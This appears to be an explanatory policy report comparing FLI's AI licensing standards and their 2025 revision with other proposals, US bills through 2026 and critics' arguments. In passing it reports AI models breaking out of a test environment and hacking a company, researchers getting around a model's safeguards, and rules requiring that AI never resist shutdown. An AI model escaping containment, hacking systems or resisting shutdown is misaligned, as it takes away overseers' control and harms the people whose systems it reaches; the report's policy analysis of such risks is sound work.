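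| *Certified Safe* | A government regulator | Before large-scale training and again before release | Only the largest projects | Experiments that demonstrate the model's safety |

The two senators published their framework in September 2023. Senator Blumenthal's office says the licence depends on the programmes a developer maintains, and WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) describes it as a licence for companies. A licensed company could apparently train its next model without a new application, while FLI would require approval for each system. The framework is therefore easier to run and satisfy than FLI's policy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licences for advanced models at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* hearing on 12 September 2023.

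The framework has no compute threshold. Its example, GPT-4, was at the frontier in 2023, but a law that used it as the standard would now cover a great many developers.

Months before FLI made 10²⁶ FLOP the ASL-3 trigger, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested the same number. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under their proposal, everything below that number would be exempt, so that universities and small companies could be certain the rules didn't apply to them. FLI also uses capability triggers, so its approach covers more of the dangerous models but gives small developers less certainty.

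Anderljung and colleagues were also more cautious about timing. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate, and they feared it would overburden developers of 2023 systems. But they saw good reasons to license development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first.

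Two of their ideas would fix gaps in the SSP. First, a formula could lower the compute threshold as new models score better on standard tests, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation, without waiting for an international agency to revise the number. Second, they suggested minimal rules for publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute, because someone could download an open model just below the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the threshold.

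Miotti's proposal is much stricter than FLI's. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, which Miotti describes as around the size of ChatGPT, only a multinational consortium called MAGIC could develop AI, in a secure facility with an isolated network. This cap is a hundredth of the SSP's ASL-3 trigger, and Meta's Llama 3.1 used 38 times as much compute as the cap allows. FLI would let a company build a system of any size if it could meet the standard, while Miotti would bar companies from exceeding the cap regardless of the evidence they provided.

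For models below the cap, Miotti's examples of evidence are more concrete than FLI's. A developer might have to show that breaking a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000, or that the developer can stop the model from ever generating certain content. These are only illustrations, but an inspector could at least test the first. None of the four plans requires a formal proof.

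### The 2025 revision

FLI replaced the SSP's four levels in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published on 6 February. The new scheme has five risk tiers, RT0 to RT4. The first four depend on how many of three traits a system has to a high degree:

- **Autonomy:** It can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions in the real world, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
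- **Generality:** It has a wide range of uses, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't.
- **Intelligence:** It matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.

A system with all three traits is AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, used the same tiers a month later in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on how to avoid building AGI (Aguirre, 2025). But he requires different evidence, which he describes in the essay's *Appendixes*.

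| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment, FLI | Before deployment, Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | No strong trait | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One strong trait | Nothing | Safety audits | A safety case in some instances, depending on risk and use |
| RT2 | Two strong traits | Registration | Approval of an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm | A safety case that bounds this risk, plus independent audits |
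| RT3 | All three traits (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal verification | A safety case that bounds the risk and shows that the system meets required specifications |
| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Counting traits makes the tiers easy to explain, but it also makes them a poor guide to danger. In the SSP, FLI used a chess program as its example of a system with no obligations. A modern chess program plays better than any human, so it now has one strong trait and would need a safety audit in every country where people can use it. FLI lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in a stricter tier, RT2, with o3. MuZero's developer would have to register it before training and then bound its risk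 of major harm.

The revision also makes the more serious error of regulating some dangerous models too lightly. The SSP would have placed a specialised biology model that designs pathogens as well as an expert in ASL-3. Under the revision, the model needs only an audit before release because it has only one strong trait. Aguirre's wording for RT1 is better because the requirement depends on "risk and use", so a regulator could leave the chess program alone and examine the pathogen model closely.

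A general-purpose model's tier depends largely on its autonomy. FLI placed o3 in RT2 in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic wrote that language models could use computers and take "autonomous, multi-step actions". If they do this without significant human oversight, expert-level general models have all three traits and belong in RT3. Many leading models of 2026 would then need a formal proof before release, even those that used too little compute to reach any of the SSP's triggers.

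FLI also turned 10²⁷ FLOP from a trigger into a cap, which nobody may exceed until countries agree to lift it. It added a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. Aguirre says the two caps are meant to stop AI from becoming too powerful or operating too fast.

Aguirre's appendixes also cover distillation, by adding the large model's training compute to the small model's. If the large model took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 2 × 10²⁶, the small model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁷, which is over the cap even though neither training run was. This closes a loophole, but it requires records of every model that contributed training data. Aguirre would stop tracing the chain where a human has significantly changed the data, and developers and regulators would argue about what "significantly" means.

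Below the caps, AGI no longer needs international approval. The authority that oversees the lab approves the training plan, and the authorities wherever people can use the system certify the proof. FLI removed the IAIA and the Security Council's interim role, so one great power can no longer veto another's system. But a single government can now authorise its own companies to train AGI. FLI expects governments to be careful because uncontrollable AGI would threaten the country that built it more than any adversary could. This reasoning depends on governments believing that AGI would be uncontrollable, since a government that expected to control it would see an advantage in building it first.

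FLI still requires formal verification for AGI, including a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. But it has dropped "alignment with human values" from the list of specifications, which makes the remaining proof somewhat more plausible. Aguirre keeps alignment on the list and instead relaxes the standard of evidence to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by tests and analysis, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A safety case can include a proof but doesn't have to. Aguirre's version is more practical, since developers could at least begin to write a safety case with existing methods, but it also leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

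The revised standards have no liability clause, but Aguirre's appendices contain a detailed one. Developers of systems with all three traits would be strictly liable for harm, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could face only ordinary fault-based liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe, or well below the compute caps. This would give developers a financial reason to avoid combining the three traits, even if no regulator had refused them a licence.

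The SSP scored eleven ticks on FLI's 2023 criteria, although it would have licensed systems that the revision prohibits. The revision would score ten, gaining one tick for compute limits and losing two, for liability and for an international regulator.

Aguirre also describes how a government could enforce the caps, a question FLI had left open in the SSP. The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, and could lift this pause if other countries refused to follow. Within a year, companies would register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries would come next, along with an international agency that could raise or lower the caps.

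The plan depends on control over chips. Aguirre considers enforcement feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. But at the 2023 Senate hearing, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, said that no nation or company controls a chokepoint in AI development and that developers abroad have alternatives to American chips. Nvidia sells those chips, so it has an interest in that answer. Dally was also describing the situation without an international agreement, while Aguirre's plan includes an agreement with every country that can make advanced chips. If China stayed out, Dally's objection would be much harder to answer.

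## How have Congress and critics received licensing of this kind?

No bill, hearing record or published critique appears to address FLI's Safety Standards Policy (SSP) by name. In debates about state laws, the abbreviation has another meaning. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses it for a "safety and security protocol" that a developer writes for itself. Congress and critics have responded to licensing in general, so their arguments apply to FLI's policy only where it has the feature they object to.

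### From the Senate forum to Trump's order

Tegmark was one of 23 experts at the Senate forum of 24 October 2023, six days before FLI published the SSP. He said that Congress "needs to walk the walk and pass the laws", according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. When he tried to raise superintelligence, another speaker recommended leaving it out. The forum was mainly about innovation, and the guests included Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto got one tick on FLI's scorecard.

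The four senators who organised the forums published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most rules to the Senate's committees. It asked for a way to decide when a model should need testing before release, but didn't recommend a licence.

President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as FLI's ASL-3 trigger, and to share their safety test results. Unlike FLI's policy, it didn't require them to wait for approval. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, while FLI's table has no separate threshold for such models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

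In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. It is weaker than their 2023 framework, which called for licences from the start. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a developer would have to give the Department of Energy its data, weights and architecture before deployment. The department would test the most powerful systems and report to Congress, but developers would not have to pass the tests to release their systems. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the text on congress.wiki requires that plan to recommend "licensing requirements". The senators therefore postponed licensing until the government had some test results to base it on.

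The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day of its introduction, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. A year later, after AI agents had hacked into public websites, the two senators pressed the leadership for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Trump had meanwhile chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Officials use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models to include, so the order has a capability trigger, like the SSP, but it doesn't impose the SSP's duties.

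Accounts differ on whether Trump's AI executive order forbids licensing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) says that it "does not authorize" them. Akin Gump's wording is weaker, because an agency might still have the power under another law. Under either reading, the order binds only the executive branch, and Congress could still create a licence by statute.

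The government can block a model without a licensing law. In the same month, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later in June. Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that a company in this position has no published standard to meet and can't know in advance whether its model will pass.

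FLI and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They didn't mention licensing, which FLI and Encode Justice had requested together in 2023. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies and call their demands a minimum, so the letter is better evidence of what a broad coalition could agree on than of a change in FLI's position.

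### The bills of 2026

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it shares with the SSP | What it lacks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Government tests before release | Approval of training or release | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, registration, audits, incident reports | Approval of training or release, liability to victims | Introduced in the House in July |
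| Senate draft | Government power to stop a release | Approval as the normal condition of release | Unpublished; talks stalled in September |
| Kill-switch bill | Shutdown on government order | Approval, proof that the switch works | Introduced in the House in July |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Plans before development, approval before release, international agreements | Numerical risk bounds, formal proof | Announced in September |
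| SAFE AI Act | Incident reports, outside checks | Approval of training or release | Outline published in November |

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed from a June draft called the Great American AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unlike the SSP, which sorts systems, the bill sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

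Under the SSP, a very large developer would need approval of its safety plan before training a new frontier model and approval of its risk assessment before releasing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could start training immediately and release the model with a public report on its capabilities and risks. It would have to follow its own published safety framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements, and pay for a yearly audit. It would also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its precautions are good enough, and the government would license the IVO rather than the model.

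If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. FLI's policy instead puts the burden of proof on the developer and doesn't let a refusal expire.

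The bill also sets a different standard for acceptable risk. An IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model is allowed to pose more risk. FLI would apply the same risk limit however useful the model is. But the bill does fill two gaps in the SSP. It covers internal use, and it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

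The new under secretary for AI security could raise the compute threshold but never lower it. That restriction is hard to defend after Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, because those models would fall outside the definition of a frontier model however capable they were. The revenue test creates another gap, since a developer must meet both conditions to count as large. For example, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would not have to write a safety framework.

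In its FAQ on the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defends private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a better reason: nobody yet knows when a system has been tested enough, and a paid market would attract talented people to work on the question. The obvious danger is that verifiers will please the companies that hire them. The bill bars verifiers that are not independent of the industry, revokes the licence of any verifier whose approved models prove inadequately protected, and has Congress's auditors report on the market each year.

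Safety advocates mostly saw progress. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it pre-empted so many state laws. The July bill's pre-emption is narrower, but it would still stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and it would displace much of California's SB 53.

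In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in court. The commerce secretary might also gain the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Senate draft resembles licensing, except that a developer could release its model unless the government objected. An overworked regulator would therefore delay releases under the SSP but not under the Senate draft. By late September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), and Cruz said any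 committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran adopts one element of ASL-4, the kill switch. It would require one for the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Companies could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order. FLI's requirement is much harder to meet, because nobody must be able to remove the switch and it must reach every copy. The bill would do little about a model with published weights, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

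Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill closest to the SSP, though theirs is stricter in some respects. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Under the SSP, the developer of a model that can help with such weapons may still get approval by showing that the risk is low enough. If the bill's ban applies to abilities regardless of safeguards, it could cover models already on sale.

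The latest proposal returns to milder measures. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a SAFE AI Act with mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger rules. Maloy, a Republican, said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her position is close to FLI's burden of proof, but the outline does not require a licence. A separate House draft covers liability, another part of the SSP, and would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

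Congress had little interest in voting on AI bills before the election. Committees approved eleven over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Every pending bill expires when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress and choose which bills get hearings and votes. In November, some Democrats were considering requiring a permit to train advanced AI, as Wilkins reported, which would add the step that the FRONTIER Act lacks. They could bring a licensing bill to a vote fairly easily, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, can veto them.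 Making a licensing bill law before 2029 would take many Republican votes or a change of mind by Trump.

The pattern was similar in the states, where CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng told a later Senate forum that large companies were hyping fears of AI to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he named licensing as an example and warned that burdens on open-source software would entrench today's big firms. OpenAI and Microsoft did endorse licences in 2023, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can wait for approval more easily than a start-up that needs to sell something this year.

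Legislators can answer much of this criticism by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act requires only companies with billions in revenue to hire outside verifiers, so a university would not have to. FLI can't answer the criticism as easily, because ASL-2 has no minimum for compute or revenue.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted in 2023 that licensing could work. They argued that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model without permission, and they preferred to strengthen defences against misuse. This is a serious problem for a permanent barrier but less so for a temporary one, because a delay of even a year or two gives defenders time to prepare, and the most capable new systems still come from a few companies that a regulator can find.

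### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

Ng's other main argument is that governments should regulate applications, not the technology itself. He wrote that a 100-horsepower electric motor can drive a car and a 2-horsepower motor can run a blender, but either could be used in a dangerous medical device, so it makes sense to regulate medical devices but not motors. He is probably right about a biased loan program or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because the harm depends on the use and existing regulators know the field.

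The argument for regulating applications assumes that someone puts a model to use before it does damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had sold them for that purpose, so a rule about applications would have come too late, as would a licence required only for release. This supports approving plans before training, as the SSP proposes. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that the incident also led Representative Suhas Subramanyam to seek containment rules in the FRONTIER Act.

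Ng also considered the danger too small to justify such rules. As an illustration, he put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1 percent, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at under 1 percent, and the chance that it acquires the means at under 1 percent:

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000,000 over a century

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each input is ten times too low, the result becomes 1 in 10,000. The second input is especially doubtful because AI systems built in similar ways may fail in similar ways and not catch one another's failures. Ng admitted that his assumptions were debatable and asked government agencies to produce better estimates. He and FLI agree that someone should estimate catastrophic risk numerically, but FLI would make the developer wait for the estimates.

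### Is drug approval a good model?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard historian of drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval, FLI's favourite precedent, would fit frontier AI badly. A drug is a fixed substance that a company tests for a stated purpose, but an AI model changes with each update, many companies may adapt it, and nobody can list all the ways it might do harm. Risks can also spread from one AI system to others, whereas a bad drug harms only the patients who take it.

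Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They expect regulators to learn from weaker rules and better tests first, which is roughly the order in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. FLI could reply that the unknowns are a reason for caution, and that a developer can't expect permission just because nobody knows how to test its product. This position is coherent, but it gives up part of the analogy with drug approval, which drug makers accept because they know which trials will satisfy it.

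### Constitutional limits

American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech and that requiring an export licence to publish it was unlawful. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never settled the question. Developers who publish model weights could make a similar claim. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified the free-expression implications of the June draft as a subject for later study.

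The government would answer that it is regulating what a machine does, and that weights are numbers that people run rather than read. This argument seems stronger for restricting a model that can carry out cyberattacks than for banning the publication of research about one. A licence with clear criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge would also have a better chance in court. The FRONTIER Act provides expedited hearings and judicial review for its emergency orders, while FLI doesn't mention appeals.

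FLI's international agency raises a further difficulty because Congress would have to give a foreign body a say over what American companies may build, either through a statute or through a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Would the United States fall behind China?

The objection with the most political weight is that mandatory waits would slow American companies while rivals keep going. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A mandatory wait is a real disadvantage if a rival doesn't wait. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a domestic pause without an international agreement.

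Warner argued in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the United States could strengthen AI safety without losing the race. That is easy to believe for audits and incident reports, which take little time compared with training a model, but harder to believe for ASL-4, where a developer might wait years for a proof. Supporters of the upper levels have to argue instead that winning is worthless if the winner can't control the system. That argument persuades only people who already think loss of control is likely. It also leaves the United States dependent on China's cooperation, which is why Sanders and Casar would direct the new department to seek international agreements and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

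### Critics who want stronger rules

Some critics object that proposals of this kind intervene too late. The MIRI analyst who praised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill wanted developers to disclose systems before training and before internal use, because a superintelligence could be dangerous inside the company that built it. The SSP meets the first demand, but it's unclear whether it meets the second because FLI didn't define deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, similarly objects that under the FRONTIER Act the government would learn about many small failures but could act only on large ones. Three of the act's four kinds of incident are reportable even if they cause no harm, but the government could issue an emergency order only if a catastrophe were imminent.

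People who think nobody can make superintelligence safe oppose even strict licensing, because it creates an office whose job is to eventually approve such systems. Sanders and Casar would ban them, and FLI moved in this direction in 2025 when it turned its highest compute trigger into a cap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had praised the kill-switch bill, declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and asked for "a more measured approach". His organisation and FLI had both signed the letter to Senate leaders a week earlier.
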